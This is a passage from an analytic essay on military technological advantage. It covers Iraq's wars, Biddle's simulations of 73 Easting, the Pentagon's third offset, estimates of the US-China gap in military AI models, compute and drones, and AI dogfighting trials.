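After the 2003 invasion, American forces captured many tapes and documents of Saddam's meetings. They show that his government took the danger seriously but expected to survive it. In August 1990, Iraqi military intelligence warned his office that the West would probably try an embargo and, if that failed, a larger attack. Saddam told a Soviet delegation in October that the signs pointed to an American victory, but he thought Iraq would win. Woods (2008) traces the reasons for this confidence through several such records in *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma’arik (The Mother of All Battles)*.

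Saddam's advisers did not think that the quality of weapons would decide the war. Taha Ramadan, a senior member of his ruling council, predicted that fighting America would be easier than the recent war with Iran, since the United States was far away and its troops could last only three years. Another member, Izzat al-Duri, thought the Americans might drop nuclear bombs on two or three cities, but he still wanted to fight and hoped to divide the American public as the Vietnam War had done. In Woods's reading, Saddam aimed for a political victory, which he would win if his army endured and the coalition against him fell apart.

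The historian Amatzia Baram, in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, describes Saddam as confident that his army could fight the Americans to a standstill in Kuwait and win a favorable ceasefire. Saddam also expected the Americans to withdraw early for fear of casualties. His advisers knew that giving him bad news was dangerous, which worsened the kind of disagreement about the odds that makes a settlement impossible.

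But the captured records point to other causes too. Saddam told the Soviet delegation that retreat would mean "a despicable defeat" for Iraq and the Arabs, so he saw it as very damaging. At the same event as Baram, the researcher David Palkki said Saddam had believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to overthrow him. If so, he had little reason to think leaving Kuwait would make him safe. Better information about American tanks and aircraft might not have changed his mind.

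Threats did not make Saddam give up Kuwait, but deterrence apparently kept him from escalating. He dispersed thousands of chemical shells, bombs and rockets before the war and never used them. Woods thinks threats of severe retaliation are the most plausible reason. Palkki agrees that deterrence worked but doubts that any single threat explains it, because Saddam thought a nuclear attack was possible whatever he did.

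### Technology and Iraqi mistakes

The dispute over why the Coalition won with so few losses matters for AI because it concerns how much a technological lead is worth. Perry called the new weapons a revolutionary advance, and Admiral Bill Owens, a vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later said that they had made victory "inevitable". The political scientist John Mueller put more weight on the enemy. His summary, which Biddle quotes, was that the Americans "gave a war and no one showed up", and in *The Perfect Enemy* he complains that the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, explained the victory without mentioning the Iraqis.

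Biddle rejects both explanations. Air attacks had not destroyed the Iraqi army, since about 2,000 of its tanks in the area survived until the ground attack, and the elite Republican Guard had lost less than 24% of its tanks. Many conscripts surrendered, but Guard units fought back and counterattacked. Biddle estimates that at least 600 Iraqi tanks resisted, which is more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

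Better American tanks do not fully explain the result either. The US Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did, although they mostly used tanks from the 1960s without thermal sights, which detect heat and so work through darkness and dust. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training center in the California desert, American soldiers playing a Soviet-style enemy with simulated T-72s, supposedly the inferior side, had almost always beaten American units with modern M1A1 tanks.

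Biddle argues that Iraq was different because its army made serious mistakes against opponents who could exploit them. Guard crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles could not stop a shell and were visible from thousands of meters away. Forward observers failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of bombing, tank crews had also learned to take shelter outside their vehicles when they heard explosions, so many tanks were empty when the ground attack began.

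Biddle's main case is the battle of 73 Easting, where American cavalry attacked a Guard brigade in a sandstorm on February 26. The lead unit, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armored vehicles, hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Iraqis had lost 113 armored vehicles and the Americans had lost one to enemy fire.

Researchers had reconstructed the battle minute by minute, so Biddle could simulate on a computer what would have happened if the Iraqis had fought better or the Americans had been worse equipped. The table gives simulated American losses out of 68 armored vehicles. "Air supremacy" here means its indirect effect of keeping Iraqi crews out of their tanks.

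| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning only | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | almost 50 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
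| Air supremacy only | Poor positions only | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both mistakes, their losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. The American attack failed even though the Americans still had all their technology. Properly dug-in tanks stayed out of sight until the attackers came close, so thermal sights could not detect them at long range. In another run, Biddle kept both Iraqi mistakes and all the American equipment but spread the American formation out, as a badly trained unit might. American losses rose from 2 to more than 25.

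Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies much more than the gap between two skilled ones. Defenders of the technological explanation can also find support in the same table, because correcting one mistake did not help the Iraqis, and few armies fight without mistakes. On that reading, the technology set a standard that almost any opponent would have failed to meet.

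The Marines' success with old tanks is also a problem for Biddle, because it suggests that skill alone may have been enough. He replies that the Marines also benefited from air supremacy, which had left many Iraqi tanks without crews. His stronger evidence against skill alone comes from earlier wars. The Israelis in 1967 and the British against the Italians in 1941 also fought much less capable armies, but they lost soldiers at more than ten times the Coalition's rate.

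The simulations cover one battle and only a few of the things that could have gone differently, and Biddle treats them as a supplement to the historical evidence. Gentile and colleagues note that later researchers have added the Coalition's leadership, unity and supply system to the list of causes. Biddle defended the combination of skill and technology again in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). His evidence at least rules out the simplest lesson drawn from 1991, that a 20-year lead in equipment produces a rout whoever the opponent is.

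AI's effect would depend largely on whether software supplied skill as well as weapons. An AI system that reminded every unit to dig in and post lookouts would have helped Iraq more than it helped the Americans, while one that found every Iraqi mistake and attacked within seconds would have helped the Americans more.

### Baghdad in 2003

In 1999, NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days until Serbia gave up control of Kosovo. This coercion succeeded with almost no NATO combat deaths. But Serbia had refused the terms before the bombing, and its air defenses shot down an F-117 with a missile of 1960s design.

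The American lead over Iraq was larger in 2003 than in 1991. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in the first war and about two-thirds in the second. Sanctions had also kept Iraq from rebuilding its army. Saddam had already seen what guided weapons could do, but when President George W. Bush gave him 48 hours to leave the country on March 17, 2003, he stayed.

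Saddam's defeat in 1991 had not led him to expect another. In 1993 he called the Gulf War "beneficial for us", as quoted by Woods, Palkki and Stout (2012) in *The Mother of All Battles*. He had lost Kuwait but kept power, which was a success by his own standards. *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* (2010) attributes his refusal to change strategy before the 2003 war partly to the conclusions he drew from 1991.

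Saddam also had hopes that had little to do with weapons. He relied mainly on France and Russia to prevent an invasion, according to an account in the New Zealand Herald, and he believed that his troops would resist heroically if it came. *Understanding Saddam*, published in The National Interest, reports that Iraqi officers told American interviewers he expected only a short, punitive air campaign. Even a ruler who knows he is weaker can therefore doubt that the stronger side will launch a full invasion.

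American troops entered Iraq on March 20, 2003, and took Baghdad on April 9. The United States lost about 140 service members by May 1, when Bush declared major combat over, and close to 4,500 by the time its troops left at the end of 2011. Insurgents hid among civilians and avoided the open battles at which the Americans excelled. The precision offset shortened the war against Saddam's army but did far less to help the United States govern the country or persuade its new opponents to stop.

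The occupation also reduced the United States' lead over other rivals. As Gentile and colleagues recount, the Pentagon turned from preparing for major wars to fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2009 it canceled Future Combat Systems, the Army's large program of networked vehicles and sensors. Meanwhile China and Russia bought long-range missiles and air defenses that would endanger American forces that came close.

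### The third offset, 2014 to 2018

In January 2014, four months before Robert Work became deputy secretary of defense, he and his colleague Shawn Brimley argued in a paper that the United States had enjoyed "a virtual monopoly" in networked guided weapons since the end of the Cold War, and that this monopoly was ending. By that account, the precision lead lasted a little over twenty years. For most of that time, the United States faced no serious competitor, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and China was still building up.

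In 2015 Work set out five uses for robots and AI:

- Learning systems would handle tasks too fast for people, such as defending against cyberattacks.
- Computers would help commanders and pilots make sense of information and choose what to do.
- Wearable electronics and similar aids would help individual soldiers.
- Crewed aircraft and vehicles would work in teams with uncrewed ones.
- Networked weapons would keep working when an enemy jammed their communications.

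He wanted new organizations and ways of fighting to go with them, and he wanted the Pentagon to treat China and Russia as rivals, which was then an unpopular view in the government.

By 2018 the third offset had produced useful but modest results. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which looked for new uses for existing equipment, adapted the SM-6 air-defense missile to attack ships. It also worked on swarms of small drones and on a plan to use old B-52 bombers as flying missile stores. A new unit for buying commercial technology found a team of engineers who built Navy commandos a small drone that could enter and map a room before anyone went in. The contract cost $1.5 million. Project Maven, which began in 2017, used AI to find objects in drone video. Some of the advanced weapons research remains secret, so this list may leave out the most important results.

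None of it gave the United States a visible lead over China. RAND (July 2018) still described the military balance as worsening for the United States. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) doubted that AI and autonomy would favor the United States for long, even if they worked well.

CNA notes that the Pentagon had paid for most of the technology behind the first two offsets, whereas commercial companies were developing nearly all of what the third one needed. Those companies sold to the whole world and manufactured in China. One official told Gentile and colleagues that pulling ahead was "nearly impossible if the Chinese were in the car with us". The companies also had limited interest in military customers. Google's employees protested against Project Maven, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract.

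The "third offset" label disappeared after Work left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, had little interest in the effort, and Defense Secretary James Mattis saw it more as a way of finding new capabilities than as a strategy. The panel that had run it last met in the summer of 2018. By then many of Work's ideas were official policy. The 2018 National Defense Strategy put competition with other great powers ahead of terrorism, and Gentile and colleagues argue that the third offset ended largely because it had succeeded in changing how the Pentagon thought. They think it is too early to say whether it offset anything that China or Russia had.

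### The wars missing from the record

A list of wars is a poor measure of what these offsets achieved, because it leaves out the wars they deterred. Suppose a state with a large military lead has 20 rivals, each of which would like to seize something from it or its allies. Sixteen see that they would lose, so they do nothing. The other four misjudge the odds and fight. Someone who studied only the wars would see four failures and no successes, even though the lead deterred 80% of the rivals. If the lead then grew and deterred two more, the list would shrink to two wars, but the apparent success rate would still be zero.

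Studying only wars creates a selection problem, because it leaves out the cases where deterrence worked. Korea, Vietnam and the two Iraq wars are all cases where American superiority did not prevent a war. Lists of crises are only partly better, because they leave out leaders who gave up the idea of attacking before a crisis began.

The opposite mistake is to credit the lead with every peaceful year. If ten of the 16 quiet rivals in the example never meant to attack, the lead prevented only six wars, but an outside observer would see the same peace. The Soviet Union presents this problem, because its leaders may never have wanted to invade Western Europe. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) describes how little scholars know, after eight decades, about the effects of nuclear weapons on world politics, and attributes much of this to problems of method.

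It helps somewhat to look at how behavior changed as the lead changed. For example, peace between the United States and the Soviet Union outlasted American nuclear superiority. Archives can help more if they contain plans that a government dropped out of fear.

In October 1994, Saddam again moved Republican Guard divisions toward Kuwait. The United States rushed troops and aircraft to the Gulf, he pulled the divisions back, and in November Iraq formally recognized Kuwait's border. A count of wars leaves this episode out, but it is better evidence than anything from 1990 that a proven military lead can make an opponent back down. The demand was also much smaller, since Saddam had to give up only a move he had just made.

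The wars that do happen are also an unusual sample because they tend to involve opponents who thought they had a chance. Some, like China when it intervened in Korea, had hidden strengths, while others, like Iraq in 1991, were badly mistaken. Wars against a leading power can therefore turn out harder or easier than its advantage would suggest. Both of the great demonstrations of precision weapons were also wars against Saddam Hussein, whose aides were afraid to tell him the truth. A better-informed government might have left Kuwait in 1990, and then there would have been no Gulf War to cite as evidence.

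## Measure the lead in military AI

The American lead in precision weapons lasted a little over twenty years. Analysts measure the gap between the best American and Chinese AI models in months. But an army also needs computers to run a model, units trained to work with it, and enough drones and missiles to act on its output. The United States is far ahead of China in some of these and behind in others, so an assessor should estimate each gap separately.

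### Models

The usual way to measure the lead is to take the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and look up when an American model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On December 3, 2026, the strongest was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337 on a combined index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American model as of December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

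The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since. Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous flagship, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer. If Moonshot published those weights on July 27 as planned, and no other Chinese open model improved on K3, the gap had doubled to more than six months by the time K3.1 Pro replaced it.

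In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a larger gap, putting the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model did worse in private testing than its developer's report suggested. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, so private ones are a better guide to how it will handle new problems.

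Kimi K3 then cast doubt on these estimates in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials had taken comfort in a supposed lead of six to 12 months. The new model beat the best American ones on a test of front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see. But a joint evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found it significantly below the leading models at cyber tasks such as developing exploits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it probably did better on tests than in practice and guessed it was about six months behind overall.

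More recent estimates still differ. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks they could complete. That lag means closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, for example 12 hours instead of seven. In November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs were six to nine months ahead. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gave nine months as the upper end.

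A fair range is therefore two to nine months, and the gap has probably narrowed over two years. The British institute put open models six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind later, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. All these figures compare released models, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

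### Computing power

China is much further behind in computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has about 7% as much capacity as the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

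Cottier and Bye worked this out from satellite images. The size and number of a building's cooling units show roughly how much heat it can remove, and so how much power its computers can use. Four buildings at Horinger had enough cooling for powerful AI chips, and three of them were running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were inside, and estimated that there were about 113,000. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the central estimate, so Horinger could have 3% to 12% of its computing power, which is a large gap even at the top of the range.

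At the national level, Wang puts total American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. The gap in new production is larger. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. David Feith, on the Hudson Institute's website, quotes an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much as the United States in 2026. The gap in total capacity is smaller because Chinese companies have also bought American chips.

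A trained model is a file that its owner can easily copy, but every copy needs chips to run. Suppose two countries have equally good models, and one chip takes an hour to plan an air mission. The country with 14 times as many chips can plan 14 times as many missions in that hour, or use 14 times as much computing power on each. The difference hardly matters on a single test question, because both countries have enough chips to answer it. In a war lasting months, it could affect how much drone video each side can analyze and how quickly engineers can retrain software after the enemy changes its jamming.

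The advantage has limits. If a country's armed forces needed the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, Horinger alone could supply four times that amount. Extra American computers would then help more with research and the economy than with the fighting. Data centers are also of little use to a drone that has lost its radio link. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, stresses that ships, aircraft and forward bases often need models small enough to run on the hardware they carry.

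### Forces in service

No public list shows which AI systems each military actually uses. The best-known American system is Maven, which now combines drone video with many other kinds of intelligence to help commanders choose targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Emelia Probasco (2024) reported that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use Maven to match the targeting work that took more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces also used Maven against Iran in 2026.

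In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* describes the strategy's seven leading projects. Among them, Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technologists, Agent Network is meant to bring AI agents into battle planning, and Ender's Foundry uses AI for combat simulation. Every service and major command had 30 days to name at least three projects that would follow the same pattern. A monthly "barrier removal board" can waive internal rules that the law does not require. The Pentagon also wants to integrate new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

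The strategy is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants than of what its soldiers have. In its analysis, the institute notes that the department has usually failed at adopting technology, not at inventing it. The institute expects enforcement to be the hardest problem, because offices may refuse to share data or accept each other's security approvals. Sharing data more widely would also give spies more to steal.

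Chinese military writers call the equivalent change "intelligentization". They see it as the stage after mechanization and "informatization", the spread of computers and networks through the force. A CSET study found 2,857 AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defense institutes were at the center of this market, but a growing number of other firms also won contracts. China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to make it easy for the PLA to buy what civilian companies invent.

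China displayed robotic "wolves" at its military parade in September 2025. A parade or a contract is evidence that a machine exists or has been ordered, but not that a unit can use it in combat. China has not fought a major war since 1979, whereas the Pentagon lists data from real combat as one of its advantages. The United States is probably ahead in AI that works in the field, but nobody outside the two governments can reliably estimate its lead in months.

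### Drones and munitions

China has the clearest advantage in making small drones. The Chinese company DJI alone makes roughly 70% of the world's commercial drones, and American manufacturers have relied on Chinese parts. In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone.

US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Reuters in November 2025 that the Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted to buy at least a million within two to three years. Ukraine, with a far smaller economy, already built millions a year. If an army lost 2,000 small drones a day, a stock of 50,000 would last 25 days. An earlier Pentagon program, Replicator, set out in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then.

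The United States makes excellent long-range missiles, but too few for a long war with China. In *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Seth Jones (2023) estimated that American forces would run out of some types in less than a week of fighting over Taiwan. The war with Iran will have used up part of the American stock. China does not publish how many missiles it makes, so outsiders can identify American shortages more easily than Chinese ones.

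Better software can make each missile more effective, but it cannot increase the number of missiles in stock. An army with a million drones may still waste most of them if its software is poor.

### How a lead shrinks

Rivals can imitate a model without access to its code or weights. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so they only need to be able to ask the teacher questions. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers spent about $600 teaching a small model to follow instructions. That figure excludes the cost of training the version of Meta's Llama they started with, which was about $82,000.

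Elbaum considers distillation a major reason the gap between top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts also credited the companies' efficiency. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Moonshot improved its model even after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation, and argues that distillation can help a follower catch up but not take the lead. Moonshot's improvement is fair evidence that Chinese progress does not depend on distillation alone. Distillation may still have contributed, because Moonshot could have collected the American models' answers earlier or found ways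 around the defenses.

Releasing a model's weights gives others the whole model. Once Moonshot had published the weights of K3.1 Pro, any army could adapt it without permission from Moonshot or any government. Dotterrer recalls that when Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks. Research papers also spread the methods used to build models.

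Thieves can take either a finished model or the knowledge needed to build one. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. Hiring researchers is a legal way to transfer knowledge. According to figures Dotterrer quotes, the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. Wang notes that high salaries and plentiful computing power still attract many Chinese researchers to America.

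These methods make it unlikely that a released model will stay ahead for more than a few months, although they don't give a rival more chips or better-trained soldiers. Elbaum therefore wants the Pentagon to arrange exclusive access to important new models before their public release, which would give American forces a head start that distillation could not immediately erase.

### How a lead could grow

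Computing power is the strongest reason to expect the gap to widen. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI's page on the Chinese site, projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at that rate, Horinger's share of the largest site's capacity will fall from 7% to about 3%.

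American export controls keep Huawei from getting enough advanced memory and manufacturing equipment. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. But the White House can loosen the controls, as it did in December 2025 when it allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

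AI could also speed up AI research, which is why Aschenbrenner predicts a decisive lead. Suppose an American lab starts six months ahead and then works twice as fast, while its Chinese rival keeps its old pace. After a year, the American lab has made two years of progress at the old pace and the Chinese lab has made one, so the gap has grown from six months of ordinary progress to 18. Yet Raschka's method would show a gap of only nine months, because the American lab passed its rival's present level nine months ago. When progress accelerates, a gap in calendar months understates the difference in ability. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

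In the example, only one side speeds up, but Chinese labs also use AI in their research, and distillation lets them copy some of the results. Mozilla's figures suggest that the lead is shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but neither trend has lasted long enough to be conclusive.

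### Why armies gain slowly

Even a growing lead in models can't affect a war until the armed forces put the models to use. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that who adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much money and how much reorganization it requires. Nuclear weapons are expensive, but a state can add them without rebuilding its whole army. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require a navy to promote different officers and plan battles differently. Rich states can raise the money more easily, but a large and successful military may find the reorganization especially hard.

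In a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz compared AI to the internal combustion engine and electricity, which have many uses. He expected commercial AI to spread quickly and give little advantage to the first country that has it. A lead would last longer if the most useful military systems had few civilian equivalents or needed scarce hardware.

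In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI to electricity. They treat both as general-purpose technologies, the economists' term for inventions that eventually change most of the economy. They argue that such technologies affect armed forces broadly but late, and that much of the benefit comes indirectly, through more productive industry. Companies were selling electric power by the 1880s, but its full military effects came decades later, after armies had radios and factories had reorganized around electric motors. On this view, the country that gains most from AI will have many engineers who can apply it and many industries that use it. The United States has advantages in software and chips, and China in manufacturing.

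AI may spread faster than electricity did, since it runs on computers that armies already own and can write much of the code that connects one system to another. Careers and habits are harder to change. Dotterrer was in the first class of a US Army program that trains officers in machine learning. Its graduates have had worse promotion results than the Army as a whole, because study and technical work take up years when they would normally complete the assignments needed for promotion. An army whose specialists are held back this way will gain less from a good model.

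The Special Competitive Studies Project made adoption the center of its Offset-X strategy. The first version, in 2023, called for dispersed units linked by networks, teams of people and machines, and "counter-autonomy", meaning ways to disrupt or deceive an enemy's AI. The later emphasis on learning speed is supported by a simple calculation. If one army updates its software every month and another every year, the first army's software will be about two weeks old on average and the second's about six months old. The first army therefore has a lead of more than five months even if both use the same models, but only as long as its rival updates slowly.

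### From a test score to a battlefield

The gap between two countries' models can be a misleading measure of the lead in military AI, because it leaves out how quickly each country's forces adopt new models. A country's lead in deployed AI is its lead in models plus the time its rival takes to field a new model, minus the time its own forces take. Suppose American models are six months ahead, and China needs 12 months to put a new model into service. If American forces need 24 months, China will field equally good AI six months earlier (6 + 12 − 24 = −6). If American forces need only one month, they will be 17 months ahead.

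Even this calculation assumes that the tests measure something armies need. Kimi K3 was ahead at designing web pages and behind at hacking in the same month, and neither result shows how well a small model on a drone would recognize a tank under camouflage netting. A few percentage points on a leaderboard also have no fixed value in combat. A better score changes little if both sides' software finds nearly every target, and it overstates what the software can do if that software fails whenever the enemy jams its signals.

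Cyberattacks come closest to an exception, because they depend largely on the model itself and don't require anyone to build missiles. A lead of a few months in finding software flaws could matter a great deal if it let one side find flaws that the other had not yet fixed. The attacker would still need a way into the enemy's military networks, which may be isolated or run unfamiliar software.

The table keeps the four measures apart, because a lead in one may do little to offset a weakness in another.

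| Measure | Gap in late 2026 | Direction | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | United States ahead by about two to nine months | Narrower than in early 2025, but faster AI research could widen it | Moderate: results vary by test and date, and private models may be better |
| Computing power | United States ahead by about 7 to 1 in total and at least 25 to 1 in new chips | Probably widening, unless China can buy many more American chips | Moderate: estimates differ severalfold, and the share available for military use is unknown |
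| Forces in service | United States probably ahead | Both countries are trying to adopt AI faster | High: much is secret, and Chinese systems have little combat record |
| Drones and munitions | China well ahead in small drones; the balance in advanced missiles is unclear | The United States is trying to expand production | High: China does not publish its output, and wartime production could differ greatly |

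## Work out what better AI is worth in air combat

Air combat offers some of the most direct evidence of what better military AI is worth, because engineers can have two programs fly the same aircraft against each other and measure the kill ratio, the number of enemy aircraft destroyed for each one lost. A rule from the First World War then gives a rough estimate of how many extra aircraft the side with the worse AI would need to compensate.

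### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Between September 2019 and August 2020, DARPA ran a contest in which eight teams wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in a dogfight, a close-range battle between aircraft. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the teams ranged from major defense contractors to a firm of four people. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and a set of practice opponents. The simplest opponent flew straight and level.

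The laboratory's best opponent learned to fight through reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and receives rewards for good results. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that it trained against its own earlier versions and met the more skillful ones more often. Once it won often enough, a copy of it was added to the set of opponents, and the next version had to beat that copy too. The simulator ran much faster than real time, so the software could train on a huge number of fights.

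*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how Lockheed Martin's engineers trained three programs to fly differently, each for up to a month. One tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. The other two attacked from any direction, including head-on, and one of them took more risks to do more damage. Ten times a second, a fourth program chose which of the three to use.

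The winner was Heron Systems, a small Maryland company. Ben Bell, who helped lead its team, recalled that its software still flew badly a week before the first trial (Breaking Defense, 2020). Nine months later it won the final. In the knockout rounds, each pair of programs fought 20 times.

| Match, August 2020 | Kills |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI (semifinal) | 13–2 |
| Heron against Aurora (semifinal) | 17–2 |
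| Heron against Lockheed Martin (final) | 16–4 |
| Heron against a human F-16 pilot | 5–0 |
| Lockheed Martin against a human F-16 pilot | 5–0 |

Heron's human opponent, call sign "Banger", had graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors and flew with a virtual reality headset. Heron's software usually shot him down as the two aircraft first met. He survived those early passes only in the fifth fight, by maneuvering hard out of the geometric plane of the two aircraft's turns.

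The rules suited a computer. There were no missiles or radar. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. The damage was greatest at 500 feet and fell steadily to nothing at 3,000. The software received the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without the errors of real sensors, and could adjust the controls 50 times a second. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic. The software could also make head-on gun attacks without risk in a simulator, whereas a pilot in a real aircraft might die in a collision.

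Five fights are also a small sample. A program that won only 55% of its fights against Banger would still win five in a row about once in 20 attempts. The two 5–0 results together are stronger evidence that the software was better than an expert at this particular game. DARPA's program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, described the game as a "limited environment".

### Why a close contest gave a lopsided score

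Heron and Lockheed Martin were much more evenly matched than you would expect from the 16–4 score. Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin report that their aircraft scored 7% more shots than Heron's, but from farther away, so each shot did less damage. Inside 800 feet, their aircraft tended to break off and look for a better position, while Heron's kept attacking. Most of the fights Lockheed Martin lost ended in the first head-on exchange, and Heron's aircraft typically came out with little health left. When Lockheed Martin's aircraft survived that exchange, it usually gained the advantage.

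Pope and colleagues suspect that two of their training choices caused the problem. They gave the simulated aircraft ten times their normal health so that the software would get more practice at shooting, and this may have taught it to be too patient. The software also had no data on how much health its opponent had left, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent go.

A duel can turn a small difference in skill into a large difference in kills. Suppose two aircraft, A and B, fly at each other, and ten hits will destroy either one. A scores a hit every second, and B scores one every 1.05 seconds. A lands its tenth hit after ten seconds, when B has landed only nine. If chance played no part, A would win every time despite being only 5% faster.

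The same sensitivity makes kill ratios unreliable. When Pope and colleagues ran identical software on two types of graphics chip, its outputs differed by about one part in a million. Over many decisions these differences added up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. Results also depended on the opponent. The more cautious of the two shooting programs did better against aggressive opponents than against defensive ones, while the riskier one did slightly better against defensive opponents.

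Chance also affects the score. A result of 16 wins in 20 fights is consistent with Heron's program having a long-run win rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Those rates correspond to kill ratios of roughly 1.3 to 1 and 16 to 1.

Both programs had beaten a human pilot 5–0, so a government that tested its AI only against its own pilots could not have told which was better. Two rival governments with such results might both expect to win. The loser could also catch up quickly, since correcting a mistake in an AI's training takes weeks, while designing a new fighter takes years.

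### Tests with real aircraft

The US military next put AI into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose flight controls can imitate those of other aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), software flew it in 12 tests against simulated opponents in December 2022. Some were dogfights against other AI programs, and others were long-range fights. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that there were 21 test flights in less than a year, and that engineers made more than 100,000 changes to lines of flight-critical software in that time.

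In September 2023, the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot, in what DARPA (2024) describes as the first such tests in the air. The aircraft began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. A safety pilot sat in the X-62A throughout. The software obeyed the rules that pilots follow in training, which the simulated contest had not required.

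The flights showed that AI could dogfight safely, but DARPA's announcement gave no score, so they did not show that it was better than the pilot. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, said at the time that no civil or military process existed for certifying machine-learning software to fly an aircraft. An air force may therefore have a very good AI pilot long before it can put one into ordinary squadrons.

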